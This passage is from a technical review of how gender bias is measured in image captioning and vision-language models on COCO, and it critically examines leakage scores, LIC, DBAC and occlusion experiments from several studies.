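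The results for the toaster and the hair dryer are especially doubtful because these objects are among the rarest in COCO. SigLIP always selects 50 images, so if fewer than 50 images in a set contain a toaster, some of the selected images won't have one. In those images, the covered patches contain whatever SigLIP found most like a toaster. Tokas and colleagues recognize that an object may be missing from the images, and they divide by the standard deviation to lower the scores of such objects. This works only if the results are erratic. If the substitutes are mostly kitchen counters with men behind them, the results could be consistent even though they have nothing to do with toasters.

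Covering patches can also hide part of the person. A hair dryer is usually close to someone's hair, and the patches that best match "tie" may well include some of the shirt or a beard. The captioning model then loses information about the person as well as the object, but the score attributes the whole change to the object.

This could even explain which column an object is in. Suppose most of the 50 photographs for "backpack" show men. Covering anything that helps the model recognize them, such as a shoulder, would lower the probability of "man" and give the backpack a positive score. If most of the photographs showed women, it would lower the probability of "woman" and give a negative score. The two columns might then reflect who is in the photographs, even if no model used the objects. A simple control would be to cover equally large patches elsewhere in the same photographs and compare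 the change, but Tokas and colleagues describe no such control for the captioning test.

*Hide and Seek* tested its method on models that recognize objects in everyday photographs. For comparison, it used a second program to locate each concept more precisely, covered exactly that area and measured the change in the model's output. The method's rankings correlated with this standard at 0.26 to 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was better than the earlier methods tested, none of which exceeded 0.22, but it still leaves a lot of noise in the ranking of any single object. The correlations were higher on photographs of faces, between 0.42 and 0.62.

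### Is food a cue for "woman"?

Sabir and Padró's example of leakage was a model that associates women with food. The evidence for this association is mixed and depends on the food.

The oldest evidence comes from Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, who found that knives, forks and spoons are associated with women in COCO, and that a model trained to label objects and gender strengthened all three associations. The model also associated keyboards and computer mice more strongly with men, raising each object's ratio by over 0.10. Like the cooking result, these changes come from a model that labelled images and did not write captions.

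Sabir and Padró list Gender Scores for a random selection of objects, including several foods. Pizza scores 0.35 with "man" and 0.32 with "woman", and cheeseburgers also lean slightly towards men. Bananas (0.30 and 0.32) and ice cream (0.14 and 0.15) lean towards women, while bagels score the same for both. These differences are all small, and they describe associations in text. If anything, they suggest that the language models involved don't treat food as one category either.

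The lists from *Hide and Seek* are the only evidence here that comes from changing a captioning model's input. Cake and carrots pushed captions towards female words, but sandwiches pushed them towards male words in as many models as cake pushed them towards female words. Toasters, though kitchen objects, pushed captions towards male words in eight models. A general rule linking food or kitchens to women would not produce this pattern. The models seem to have learned a separate association for each object, perhaps from who was holding it in COCO.

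Cake was the most consistent female-leaning object of the 79, but Tokas and colleagues found that it pushed captions towards female words in only seven of the ten models. It pushed them towards male words in LLaVA, BakLLaVA and GPT-4o, which are vision-language models and closer to the systems people use now than the older captioning models on the list. Seven of ten is a weak majority, because about 14 of the 79 objects would lean female in seven or more models if the direction of every effect were a coin toss.

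A different measure also separates some newer models from the older ones. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) compares how strongly objects predict gender in the captions of 13 models and in COCO's human captions. Its score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the association is stronger in the model's captions. It was positive for eight models and highest, at 0.27, for the type of network Vinyals and colleagues introduced. It was negative for LLaVA (−0.07), BakLLaVA (−0.03) and Florence (−0.10), none of which trained on COCO's captions.

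The score combines all objects, so it can't show whether food contributed. Two models that did train on COCO's captions also had negative scores, so the training data can't be the whole explanation. Still, both studies give a reason not to assume a vision-language model has the same associations as an older captioning model. Finding out whether GPT-4o writes "woman" because of a cake requires testing GPT-4o itself, and the only test so far suggests otherwise.

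## What does leakage mean when gender is guessed from the rest of the caption?

Classifier leakage, the older technical sense of the term, is how well a separate classifier can guess the person's gender from everything except the gender words, regardless of whether the captioning model writes "woman" or "man". The classifier may receive a caption with its gender words hidden or, as in the test by Meister and colleagues, just a list of objects, where a handbag suggests a woman.

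### Guessing gender from a list of objects

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, measured classifier leakage in models that list the objects in an image. They call the classifier an attacker, because it recovers information that the list was not meant to reveal. They trained one attacker on the object labels that people had given COCO's images, and tested it on other images:

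dataset leakage = correct guesses from the human labels / number of images

They trained another attacker on the output of an object-recognition model:

model leakage = correct guesses from the model's output / number of images

Both attackers worked with equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Dataset leakage on COCO was 67.72%, which means an attacker given only the objects guessed the person's gender correctly for about two images out of three. Model leakage was 70.46%, although the model had been trained only to recognize objects.

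The difference of 2.74 percentage points between these two figures understates how much leakage the model added. The model made many mistakes, with an F1 score of 53.75 out of 100. This score combines the share of listed objects that are really there with the share of real objects that are listed. Random mistakes remove clues to gender, since an attacker can't use a handbag that the model missed. A model with this many random mistakes should therefore leak less than the human labels.

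To find out how much less, Wang and colleagues randomly changed the human labels until they had the same F1 score as the model. Leakage from these damaged labels was 60.53%. They then compared the two at equal accuracy to get the bias amplification, the amount by which a model's output ties gender to other content more strongly than its training data do:

bias amplification = 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 percentage points

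Random mistakes would have given a result of about zero, so the model's mistakes must have followed gender to some extent. For instance, it may have listed handbags that weren't there more often for women than for men. When Wang and colleagues blacked out the people in the images, the amplification fell to 5.96 points, so some of it had come from the people's appearance.

However, the two leakage measurements are not fully comparable, because the attacker for dataset leakage received a yes or no for each object, while the attacker for model leakage received the model's raw scores. A weak score for "handbag" may be a clue to gender even when it is too low for the model to list a handbag, so part of the 9.93 points could come from the extra detail in the scores.

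### Does balancing the data help?

Wang and colleagues also removed images from COCO until each kind of object appeared about equally often with women and men. This left 3,078 images of each gender. Dataset leakage fell to 53.15%, close to chance, but leakage from a model trained on these images was still 63.22%. At equal accuracy, amplification was 10.37 points, slightly more than before balancing. Amplification also rose for the activity labels in imSitu, from 20.47 points before balancing to 21.63 after.

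They attribute this to features that are not labeled and so cannot be balanced. For example, a dataset might show women and men cooking equally often, but many of the cooking scenes might include children, who are not labeled. A model could learn to predict cooking from the children. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking for too many women. Balancing the objects labeled in COCO likewise leaves everything else in the photographs unchanged.

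Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, report a less discouraging later result. They calculated the same kind of amplification for a newer network and 12 kinds of object, using a balanced COCO set of the same size. Balancing cut it from 0.0368 to 0.0006. They treat the near-zero figure as a failure of the measure, because their network still used unlabeled objects such as skis to predict gender. But the measure isn't suited to detecting that, because the attacker receives the predicted objects and not the predicted gender. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which result is typical.

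### How LIC works

A caption is harder to analyze than a list of objects. "Cooking" and "making dinner" mean the same thing in different words, while "a man is cooking" and "a man is not cooking" share nearly all their words but mean opposite things. In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia therefore used classifiers that process the whole sentence. Their score, LIC, takes five steps:

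1. Hide the gender words. A program replaces every word on a fixed list with a placeholder. The list includes "pregnant" and "cowboy" but not "bride" or "businessman", so a few obvious clues remain.
2. Align the vocabularies. People use more varied words than captioning models do, and the extra words could make gender easier to guess from human captions, which would mask what the model adds. The program replaces any word in the human captions that the model never uses with a second placeholder.
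3. Train two classifiers to guess the image's gender label, one from the human captions and one from the model's. Half of the images show women and half show men, with 5,966 for training and 662 for testing.
4. Score each guess. A correct guess counts for the probability that the classifier gave it, and a wrong guess counts for nothing.
5. Average the scores for each set of captions and subtract the human average from the model's.

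For N captions, the formulas are:

LIC_M = (1/N) × sum of s × c over the model's captions

LIC_D = (1/N) × sum of s × c over the human captions

LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D

Here s is the probability the classifier gives to the correct gender, and c is 1 if its guess is correct and 0 if not. The published scores are the results multiplied by 100. A positive LIC means the model's captions reveal more about gender than the human captions do.

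The following invented example has four images. One annotator wrote "spatula", a word the model never uses.

| Gender label | Human caption after steps 1 and 2 | Probability of correct gender | Model caption after step 1 | Probability of correct gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | a (gender) holding a (unknown) in a kitchen | 0.6 | a (gender) preparing food in a kitchen | 0.8 |
| Woman | a (gender) on a skateboard | 0.3 | a (gender) riding a skateboard | 0.2 |
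| Man | a (gender) wearing a tie | 0.7 | a (gender) in a suit and tie | 0.9 |
| Man | a (gender) under an umbrella | 0.4 | a (gender) holding an umbrella | 0.4 |

A probability below 0.5 for the correct gender means that the classifier guessed the other one, so the skateboarder and the man with the umbrella count for nothing:

LIC_D = (0.6 + 0 + 0.7 + 0) / 4 = 0.325, or 32.5

LIC_M = (0.8 + 0 + 0.9 + 0) / 4 = 0.425, or 42.5

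LIC = 42.5 − 32.5 = 10

Both classifiers guess two of the four correctly. The difference comes entirely from their confidence, because "preparing food" and "suit" are stronger clues than the words the annotators used.

### Why an unbiased model scores 25

If captions contain no clues about gender, the classifier should give each gender a probability of 0.5. It will be right about half the time, and each correct guess counts for 0.5, so the average score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25, while plain accuracy would be 50%.

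The baseline of 25 assumes that the classifier is not overconfident. A classifier that guessed at random but always gave its guess a probability of 0.9 would score 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or 45. Neural networks trained on a few thousand examples are often overconfident in this way, and this scoring does not penalize confident mistakes. A score above 25 therefore does not prove that the captions reveal gender. Subtracting the human score removes the problem only if both classifiers are equally overconfident.

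### Results for nine captioning models

The table shows the main results and the percentage of captions in which each model stated the wrong gender. Vinyals and colleagues introduced the NIC network, and NIC+ is a version with extra training on images of men and women. The Equalizer version, trained to infer gender from the person in the image, has the highest LIC.

| Captions by | LIC_M (model) | LIC_D (human) | LIC | Wrong gender (%) |
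|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 43.2 | 39.5 | 3.7 | 14.3 |
| SAT | 44.4 | 39.3 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Att2in | 45.9 | 38.3 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| NIC+ | 46.7 | 39.5 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| FC | 46.4 | 37.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 48.4 | 39.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| UpDn | 48.0 | 39.0 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| OSCAR | 48.5 | 39.3 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| NIC+Equalizer | 51.3 | 39.5 | 11.8 | 7.7 |

The human scores vary slightly because step 2 fits the human captions to each model's vocabulary. They are all around 39, about 14 points above the baseline of 25, and each model adds fewer than 14 more. Most of what the models' captions reveal about gender, as LIC measures it, was therefore already in the captions people wrote.

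All nine models have a positive LIC, but some of the differences between them are too small to matter. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia trained each classifier ten times from random starting points, and the model scores typically varied by about a point, which is more than the gap between Transformer, UpDn and OSCAR. When they used a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT as the classifier, LIC fell to −0.8 for NIC and 0.3 for SAT, so the claim that every model amplifies bias depends on the choice of classifier. NIC still had the lowest score and NIC+Equalizer the highest.

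A low LIC is not necessarily good. NIC has the lowest LIC but also the worst captions, with a CIDEr score of 64.8 against 134.0 for OSCAR. A model that described every image as "a person standing" would give a classifier no clues about gender. The study reports that models with better captions tend to have a higher LIC, but caption quality accounts for only about 16% of the variation between models.

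Accurate captions can also reveal gender. The word "skateboard" suggests a man even when the image does show a skateboard. LIC allows for this by subtracting the score for human captions, but a model's captions may still be easier to classify because their wording is more regular. Annotators might describe the same scene as "doing a trick", "at the park" or "in midair", while a model writes "riding a skateboard" every time. That regularity could raise LIC even if the model treated women and men alike.

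### Two objections from Nair and colleagues

Nair and colleagues object that LIC doesn't show the direction of influence. In their example, when a model writes "a woman is holding a knife", the woman may have made it more likely to write "knife", or the knife may have made it more likely to write "woman". They recommend training on more images of women with other objects in the first case, and on more images of men with knives in the second.

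A single LIC score can't separate the influence of gender on the other words from the influence of the scene on the gender word, but it is more sensitive to the first. The classifier guesses the gender label of the image, not the hidden word, so if a knife leads a model to call a man "a woman", LIC changes only if the wrong word affects the rest of the caption. Hirota and colleagues (2023) therefore use LIC to track the first influence and the error rate to track the second. Still, a high LIC doesn't establish that gender influenced anything, since regular wording could produce the same score.

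The other objection is that LIC can make the human captions it uses as a baseline appear less gendered than they were. Suppose two annotators wrote "a man changing a tire" and "a woman changing a diaper", and the model never uses "tire" or "diaper". The first two steps of LIC turn both captions into "a (gender) changing a (unknown)". The words that distinguished them are gone, so the model appears to have added more gendering than it did.

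Nair and colleagues instead replace each missing word with the most similar word the model does use, if one is close enough. "Tire" might become "wheel" and "diaper" might become "underpants". Averaged over 13 models, this raised the human LIC score from 0.669 to 0.697 with one method of finding similar words and to 0.711 with another. The human scores in the original study were much lower, at about 39 (0.39 on this scale), so the increase can't simply be subtracted from the values in the table. But an increase of three or four points is large compared with the models' LIC values, which run from 3.7 to 11.8.

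Nair and colleagues also found that LIC depends heavily on the sentence encoder, the part of the classifier that turns a caption into numbers. They tried six encoders trained from scratch on COCO captions. All 13 models had a positive LIC with at least one encoder and a negative LIC with another, although some of the negative values were almost zero. This conflicts with the original study's conclusion that LIC is robust to the choice of encoder.

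### Separating the two directions

*Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), by Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky, introduced one score for how much gender influences a model's predictions of objects or activities, and another for the reverse. They tested the scores by removing visual clues to gender from images. The first score fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051, as expected when a model has less information about gender. The second rose because the model had to rely on the surroundings to guess gender. An earlier score that combined the two directions showed only an increase.

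Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia applied these scores to their nine captioning models. To measure how objects influence gender words, they compared how often captions mention each gender when a given object is in the image. Depending on the model, captions moved an average of 2.08 to 3.85 percentage points further towards the gender already associated with the object. The shift was 3.05 points for NIC and 3.18 for OSCAR, even though NIC got the gender wrong ten times as often.

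This is closer to object-driven leakage than LIC is, but like the gender ratios for objects, it only counts co-occurrences. It also doesn't account for the rest of the sentence.

DBAC, the score that Nair and colleagues used to compare 13 models, separates the two directions but relies on classifiers that process the whole sentence. To measure the influence of gender on objects, they hide the gender words and train a classifier to guess the gender, as in LIC. They then convert the result with Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a gender given an object to the probability of the object given the gender:

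strength = classifier's performance × P(object) / P(gender)

Here P(object) is how often the object's word occurs in the captions, and P(gender) is how common the gender is among the images. To measure the influence of objects on gender, they hide the object words instead and train a classifier to guess the object. "A man with a guitar" becomes "a man with an (object)", and if "man" makes "guitar" easier to guess, the two are associated. In both directions, they compare the strength in the model's captions with the strength in the human captions:

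DBAC = (model strength − human strength) / (model strength + human strength)

NIC's score of 0.27 for the influence of objects on gender means the association between the two is about 1.75 times as strong in its captions as in human captions.

Dividing by the sum makes the comparison relative, an idea taken from Tokas and colleagues. Suppose one model raises leakage from 0 to 0.05 and another raises it from 0.90 to 0.95. Subtraction alone gives 0.05 for both. Dividing each difference by the sum of the two leakage values gives 1 for the first model and about 0.03 for the second. The reasoning is that introducing a bias is worse than adding slightly to a large one.

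Nair and colleagues had BLIP caption COCO images in which they covered more and more of the people. The score for the influence of objects on gender rose at every stage, from 0.10 to 0.33. A separate analysis confirmed that BLIP was relying more on the surroundings. LIC did not follow the same trend.

### What the directional scores show

For the influence of gender on objects, all 13 models had negative scores, from −0.09 for NIC+Equalizer to −0.76 for LLaVA. For the influence of objects on gender, eight scores were positive, as mentioned earlier. (The signs for Att2in and BLIP differ between two of the published tables, but the count is eight in both.) Nair and colleagues conclude that the models have become fairer in choosing objects when gender is given, but that most still have a problem choosing gender when objects are given.

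If that is right, object-driven leakage is the more serious problem. But the result conflicts with LIC. Both studies include eight of the same captioning models. LIC found that all eight amplify the gender information in the rest of the caption, while DBAC, which starts from the same kind of classifier, found that all eight reduce the influence of gender on objects.

Multiplying by P(object) may explain part of the conflict. If a model names an object less often than people do, its strength falls, even when gender affects its wording just as much. A model that wrote "food" where annotators wrote "carrot" or "sandwich" would appear less biased for that reason alone.

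The score for the opposite direction has a similar weakness. In "a woman cutting an apple with an (object)", a classifier can predict "knife" from "cutting an apple" alone. Model captions with more predictable wording could therefore get a higher score without any stronger association between knives and women.

The choice of encoder also affects DBAC, though the scores vary less than LIC's within each group of encoders. With the six encoders trained from scratch, LLaVA, BakLLAVA, Florence and a model called ViT-GPT2 always had negative scores for the influence of objects on gender. With four encoders that had already learned from other text, all four models always had positive scores. FC and NIC+Equalizer changed from positive to negative. (An appendix labels these scores with the opposite direction, but the values match those in the main text.)

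The scores of six of the 13 models change sign. Nair and colleagues analyze the two groups separately because the encoders trained on other text add their own biases. But then the scores can't be used to show that newer vision-language models such as LLaVA rely less on objects than older captioning models do.

### One caption, two kinds of leakage

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in jeans holding an umbrella, and a model writes "a woman in a pink dress holding an umbrella", adding the dress because dresses often appear with women. If the model based "woman" on her face and hair, there is no object-driven leakage, and the caption counts as correct in the error rate. But with the gender word hidden, "a (gender) in a pink dress holding an umbrella" gives a classifier a strong clue, so classifier leakage goes up. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*,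 mention a pink dress on women who are not wearing one as an example of the errors that captioning models trained on COCO produce.

Suppose the same woman is standing beside a motorcycle, which leads the model to write "a man holding an umbrella". This is object-driven leakage, and the gender word is wrong. But with that word hidden, "a (gender) holding an umbrella" gives a classifier much weaker evidence of gender than the pink dress did. Swapping "woman" and "man" in every caption a model had written would make nearly all its correct gender words wrong but leave its LIC unchanged.

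Real models also rank differently on gender error and LIC. OSCAR got the gender wrong in only 1.4% of captions but had a LIC of 9.2, while NIC got it wrong in 14.3% and had a LIC of 3.7. Across the nine models in the table, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.5, though nine models are too few to establish a general trade-off. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues trained two captioning models on COCO that had the same LIC, 3.6, but error rates of 5.0% and 11.0%.

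Low error rates in newer models are therefore only partly reassuring. Xiang and colleagues found that the error rates of six vision-language models differed by less than two percentage points between men and women on COCO, but they did not measure how well gender could be guessed from the rest of the captions.

Hirota and colleagues tested detailed captions that GPT-4 with vision wrote for COCO images. The captions stated the wrong gender in only 2.5% of cases, but their LIC was 17.4, higher than that of any model in the table. Length probably accounts for some of the high LIC, since these captions average about 166 words, compared with 11 for the human captions, and so give a classifier far more text to use. Accurate mentions of a beard or a skirt raise the score, just as an invented dress does.

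## Is the gender word decided by the object, the person or habits of language?

If a captioning model relies on an object instead of the person to choose the gender word, changing only the object should change the word, or at least its probability. The model should also make more mistakes on photographs that break the usual pairing of gender with an object or setting, such as men in kitchens and women on skateboards.

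### Three routes to a gender word

A captioning model can get a gender word from the person or the objects in the image, but also from habits of language, which are patterns in text that it would follow whatever the image showed. COCO's captions mention more men than women, so "man" is more likely than "woman" to follow "a" even without an image. "Man" also often appears in the same caption as "motorcycle", and a model can learn that from the captions alone.

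Swapping one thing at a time would show whether the gender word comes from the object, the person or habits of language. The table gives invented probabilities of "man" rather than "woman" for three models that each use only one of these sources. Without other cues, all three give "man" a probability of 0.7.

| Image | Uses the person | Uses the kitchen | Uses habits of language |
|---|---|---|---|
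| A man in a kitchen | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| A woman in the same kitchen | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| The same man in an empty street | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A blank gray image | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Real models probably mix the routes, and then the influence of the object depends on how clearly the person is visible. Burns and colleagues report about one woman for every three men in their images overall, but 0.946 women for every man in the images with a kitchen. (The two-to-one lean towards women mentioned earlier comes from a different count, of words in COCO's training captions.) A kitchen therefore multiplies the odds of a woman by 0.946 / 0.333, or about 2.8. Suppose a model weighs the cues in exactly this way:

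odds of "woman" = 1/3 × effect of the kitchen × effect of the person

A full beard might divide the odds of "woman" by 50, in which case the probability is 0.7% without the kitchen and 1.9% with it. If the person is facing away and has a slight build, that might multiply the odds by 1.5, and the kitchen then raises the probability from 33% to 59%. The kitchen therefore changes the more likely word only for the second person. A model that did this would be making good use of its training data, so ordinary training does not discourage it.

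### Which part of the image affects the word?

Burns and colleagues tried to find which part of the image contributes most to the gender word. They used their balanced set of 1,000 photographs, each with a human-written caption. They divided each photograph into a 10-by-10 grid, blacked out one cell at a time and recorded how much the probability of "woman" or "man" fell at that word's position in the caption. They counted a hit if the cell with the largest effect was on the person.

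For the ordinary captioning model, the most influential spot was on the person in 42.8% of the photographs, compared with 21.3% for a point chosen at random. Another method, Grad-CAM, traces the word back through the image network without covering any of the image. With this method, the figure for photographs of men was 34.3%, compared with 19.5% for a random point.

These percentages probably understate the person's influence. A single cell can cover an entire frisbee but only a small part of someone who fills the frame. If the model recognizes a man from his hair, shoulders and jacket together, covering his hair leaves the other two visible, and the probability may hardly drop. The person could therefore contribute more than the frisbee in total, even if covering the frisbee lowers the probability more than covering any one part of the person.

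The score is also a poor measure of accuracy. Hits were more common for women (45.3%) than for men (40.4%), but on test images that, like COCO, show more men than women, the model described 34.1% of the women as men and 4.2% of the men as women. The score may be higher for women partly because they take up more of the picture. Meister and colleagues found that in COCO's training set, people labeled female fill 18% of the image on average, and people labeled male fill 13%.

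When the most influential point was not on the person, Burns and colleagues checked which object it was on. Umbrellas, benches and suitcases came up more often for women, and trucks, couches and pizzas more often for men. This suggests that the model uses objects, but the test measured support for the correct word. Even if covering an umbrella makes "woman" less likely in a photograph of a woman, adding an umbrella might not make the model call a man a woman.

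Tang and colleagues used a model with an attention mechanism, which assigns a weight to each region of the image for each word the model writes. For gender words, the region with the greatest weight was on the person in 61.1% of cases. But only 23.4% of the total weight was on the person, not far above the share of the image that people occupy in COCO. Both figures were again higher for women than for men, although the model got women's gender wrong far more often.

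Attention weights are weaker evidence than covering a cell of the image, because they do not measure how changing a region affects the word. The image network also mixes information from neighboring areas before it assigns the weights, so a region beside a person may contain information about the person. In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia object that tests of this kind need an outline of the person in every image and a model from which researchers can extract a map of influential regions, and neither is always available.

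### Breaking the link between objects and gender

COCO-GB V1 is the balanced test set described earlier, in which Tang and colleagues paired each kind of object about equally often with women and men. The training data is unchanged, so a model that learned to write "man" from a surfboard should make more mistakes on this set than on ordinary test images. They report that the average error was 7.7% on the ordinary test and 12.1% on the balanced one, and conclude that the ordinary test underestimates gender bias.

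But the balanced set differs from the ordinary one in two ways. It breaks the link between objects and gender, and it contains as many women as men. Since the models make more mistakes on women, a larger share of women raises the average error even if objects play no part. To separate the two effects, the middle column below averages each model's error rates for women and men on the balanced set as if there were three men for every woman, roughly the ratio in COCO.

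| Model | Error on ordinary test images (%) | Balanced-set error rates, three men per woman (%) | Error on balanced set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptAtt | 5.5 | 9.6 | 15.3 |
| Att | 6.7 | 9.6 | 15.6 |
| FC | 9.7 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| LRCN | 11.3 | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| Att2in | 8.3 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| NBT | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| TopDown | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.2 |

A change in objects could explain the rise from the first column to the second, which averages about 1.6 points, a little over a third of the total. With two men for every woman, this share would be somewhat more than half. The rest of the rise comes from including more women.

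The models also differ greatly. AdaptAtt's error rises by about four points in that step, while TopDown's does not rise at all. TopDown and NBT, which use an object detector (a network that finds people and things and describes each one separately), described only about 9% of the women as men. The other three models with attention averaged about 23%, and the two without it averaged 16%. Tang and colleagues suggest that attention makes a model better at picking up visual concepts but also more prone to learning associations from the context. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways.

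Even the four points for AdaptAtt may not be entirely due to objects, since women with surfboards may also be farther from the camera, wet or facing away.

In COCO-GB V2, Tang and colleagues changed the training data too. They ranked the 80 kinds of object by how much more often each appears with one gender. Starting with the most skewed objects, they moved images into a test set of 10,000 so that its pairings of object and gender were the opposite of those in the 118,062 training images. A model that chose gender words mainly by object should do very badly on this test set.

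The baseline model described 28.3% of the women as men and 4.9% of the men as women. For Att on the first balanced set, the rates were 25.1% and 4.4%. Reversing the pairings raised the errors by only about three percentage points for women and half a point for men. The comparison is loose because both the training and test images changed, but a model that followed only the objects would have made many more mistakes, about men as well as women.

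### "Man" as the default

The gap between women and men is larger than any effect of objects in these tests. A general preference for "man" would produce such a gap whatever else was in the photograph, and the kitchen results from Burns and colleagues suggest that this preference can outweigh an object cue. For kitchen images, the human captions mentioned 0.946 women for every man, while the ordinary model's captions mentioned 0.586. The model was therefore less likely than the annotators to mention a woman in a kitchen, whereas a model following the stereotype would have been more likely to.

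This can happen without any strong prejudice about kitchens. At 0.946 women per man, the probability of a woman is 48.6%. A model that used only the kitchen as evidence and always chose the likelier word would therefore write "man" every time. The kitchen would raise the probability of "woman" from 25% to 48.6% without changing any captions.

Umbrellas and motorcycles shifted the captions in the expected direction. Among captions that mention a person with an umbrella, the share with a female word rose from 0.40 in the annotators' captions to 0.64 in the model's. For motorcycles, the share with a male word rose from 0.40 to 0.81. Some of these increases may come from the model using a gender word where annotators wrote "person", which isn't necessarily a mistake.

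An object can strongly influence the gender word and still have a low error rate. The model got the gender wrong in 30.3% of the images with an umbrella and 27.7% of those with a kitchen, but in only 2.8% of those with a skateboard and 1.7% of those with a tie. Nearly everyone pictured with a skateboard or tie in COCO is labeled a man, so a model that guessed "man" from the object alone would rarely be wrong.

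### Hiding the object, the person or both

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia tried to divide the bias between objects, people and language by hiding parts of the image. They tested SAT, an older captioning model with attention, and OSCAR, the most accurate of the nine models they studied. They hid the object most strongly correlated with gender, then the person, then both, and scored the new captions with the part of LIC that measures how well a classifier can guess gender from a model's captions. The results in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* were as follows:

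| Hidden from the model | SAT | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| The most gendered object | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| The person | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Both | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Score for captions with no clues to gender | 25 | 25 |

Hiding the object lowered OSCAR's score by 2.3 points and hiding the person lowered it by 8.8. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia conclude that objects contribute very little and people much more. With both hidden, the score was still 14 points above 25, so they also conclude that the language model is a major source of bias.

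The experiment doesn't settle what determines the gender word, because LIC hides that word. If covering a cake switched OSCAR's caption from "a woman at a table" to "a man at a table", the score would not change.

Hiding the person, by contrast, removes a lot that the score measures. The model can no longer recognize and mention a beard, a dress or a suit, and it is less likely to add words that usually go with women or with men. A drop of 8.8 points would be expected if the person's gender influences the rest of the caption, which is the opposite direction from object-driven leakage.

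The comparison is also uneven because the experiment removed one object and left all the others. With a tennis racket hidden, the net, the ball and the court can still suggest the same gender. OSCAR's results show some overlap of this kind, because hiding the object lowered the score by 2.3 points when the person was visible but only 0.7 when the person was already hidden. But differences this small are uncertain, because each score varied by more than a point between training runs of the classifier.

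A more basic problem with the conclusion about language is that a model's habits of language are the same for every photograph. Without an image, a captioning model would write the same captions each time, apart from random variation, and a classifier could not tell from them which photographs showed women. Habits of language can make a faint visual clue more obvious, for example by turning a blurred street scene into "riding a motorcycle", but the clue itself has to come from the image. The remaining 14 points must therefore come from clues left in the image, or from an overconfident classifier, which can score above 25 even when it is guessing.

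Hiding the person still left plenty of clues to gender. For SAT, the researchers covered the person along the outline, so the shape of the body was still visible. For OSCAR, they deleted the features of any region that overlapped the person by more than half, which may have left features from regions that overlapped less. Both models still received the rest of the scene.

Applying the same procedure to the gender words would be more informative. Burns and colleagues did part of this. When they masked the people, their ordinary model wrote male words more than 3.45 times as often as female ones. That is close to the surplus of men in the data, which suggests a strong default to male words, but the total doesn't show how much the visible objects moved individual captions away from that default.

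### How much could text supply on its own?

Tang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about language, inferring that earlier words in a caption cannot affect the gender word and that the bias must come mainly from the image. They base this on COCO's captions, which average nine words. The gender word is usually about the second, and the words before it, such as "a" and "the", have no association with either gender.

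The argument counts against one kind of language habit, in which "kitchen" comes first in the caption and makes "woman" more likely. It doesn't rule out a default to "man", because a model can give "man" a higher probability after "a" if that sequence was more common in training. It also doesn't fully rule out the influence of later words, because these models, like Vinyals and colleagues' model, kept several partial captions at each step.

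Sabir and Padró tested which gender words language models choose from a caption's text alone, without the image. Besides GPT-2, they used BERT, which fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it. For OSCAR's captions, BERT chose a man 576 times and a woman 205 times, or 74% men. Across all seven captioning models, it chose a man 73% to 76% of the time, which is similar to the GPT-2 results described earlier and higher than the share of men in the captions themselves.

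Individual examples suggest which words were responsible. In a caption about someone with a laptop, "couch" pushed BERT towards "woman", and in other captions "motorcycle" and "pizza" pushed it towards "man". BERT never received the photographs, so these associations must come from text. They don't always match what captioning models do with images. In the test with the grid of cells, couches were among the objects that mattered more for men.

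The totals don't show how often BERT chose the same word as the captioning model. A program that ignored the captions and answered "man" at random three times out of four would produce almost the same split. Comparing the two words caption by caption would show how much of the gender in a caption is predictable from its other words. Even a high match rate wouldn't show the cause, because a model that correctly recognized a man on a motorcycle would choose the same word as BERT without relying on habits of language.

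BERT can also use the words after the gender word, which a captioning model has not yet written when it chooses that word. In "a man riding a motorcycle", for example, BERT can use "motorcycle" to fill in "man". The text-only results therefore show that the associations exist in language, but they do not show that captioning models depend on them.

More recent language models can make such associations very loosely. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) study how an irrelevant concept affects what a model writes about someone, such as when it makes a person who likes yellow a school bus driver. They found that the effect persists when the text no longer connects the concept to the person, and that a gendered concept may steer the output just by being in the scene. A similar case in captioning would be a cake on a table beside someone whose gender is unclear. The experiments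 used text, but vision-language models contain similar language models, so it is reasonable to suspect that they inherit the habit.

*Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) points towards the image instead. It examined GLIP, a model that finds objects in photographs from a text prompt, by hiding or replacing gender in the input and measuring how much of the change in bias passed through each part of the network. The image part contributed more than the text part or the part that combines them. But GLIP doesn't write captions, and its prompt is a list of object categories, which the paper notes makes the text features simpler than the image features. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a captioning model chooses between "man" and "woman".

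### Ties, lipstick and the color of the grass

All these tests require a boundary between the person and the surroundings, which can be hard to draw. A tie, for example, is both an object and part of its wearer's appearance, so two of the tests would lead to opposite conclusions about the same behavior. If the most influential cell in the grid test is on a man's tie, it lies within the outline of his body and probably counts as a hit. If Tokas and colleagues cover the same tie and "man" becomes less likely, they count this as an effect of an object.

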